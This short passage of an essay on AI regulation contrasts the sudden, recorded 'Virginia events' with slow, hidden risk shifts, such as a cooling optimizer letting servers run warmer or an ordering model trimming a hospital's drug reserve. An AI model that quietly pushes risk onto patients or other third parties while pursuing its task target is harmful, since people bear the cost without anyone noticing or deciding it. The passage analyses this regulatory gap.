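The Virginia events were unusually useful to regulators because they were large, sudden and recorded to the second, yet did little damage. A cooling optimizer that lets servers run a few degrees warmer each year, or an ordering model that trims a hospital's reserve of a drug, also shifts risk to other people, but neither causes a spike on a meter. Regulators may therefore not write a rule until people get hurt.
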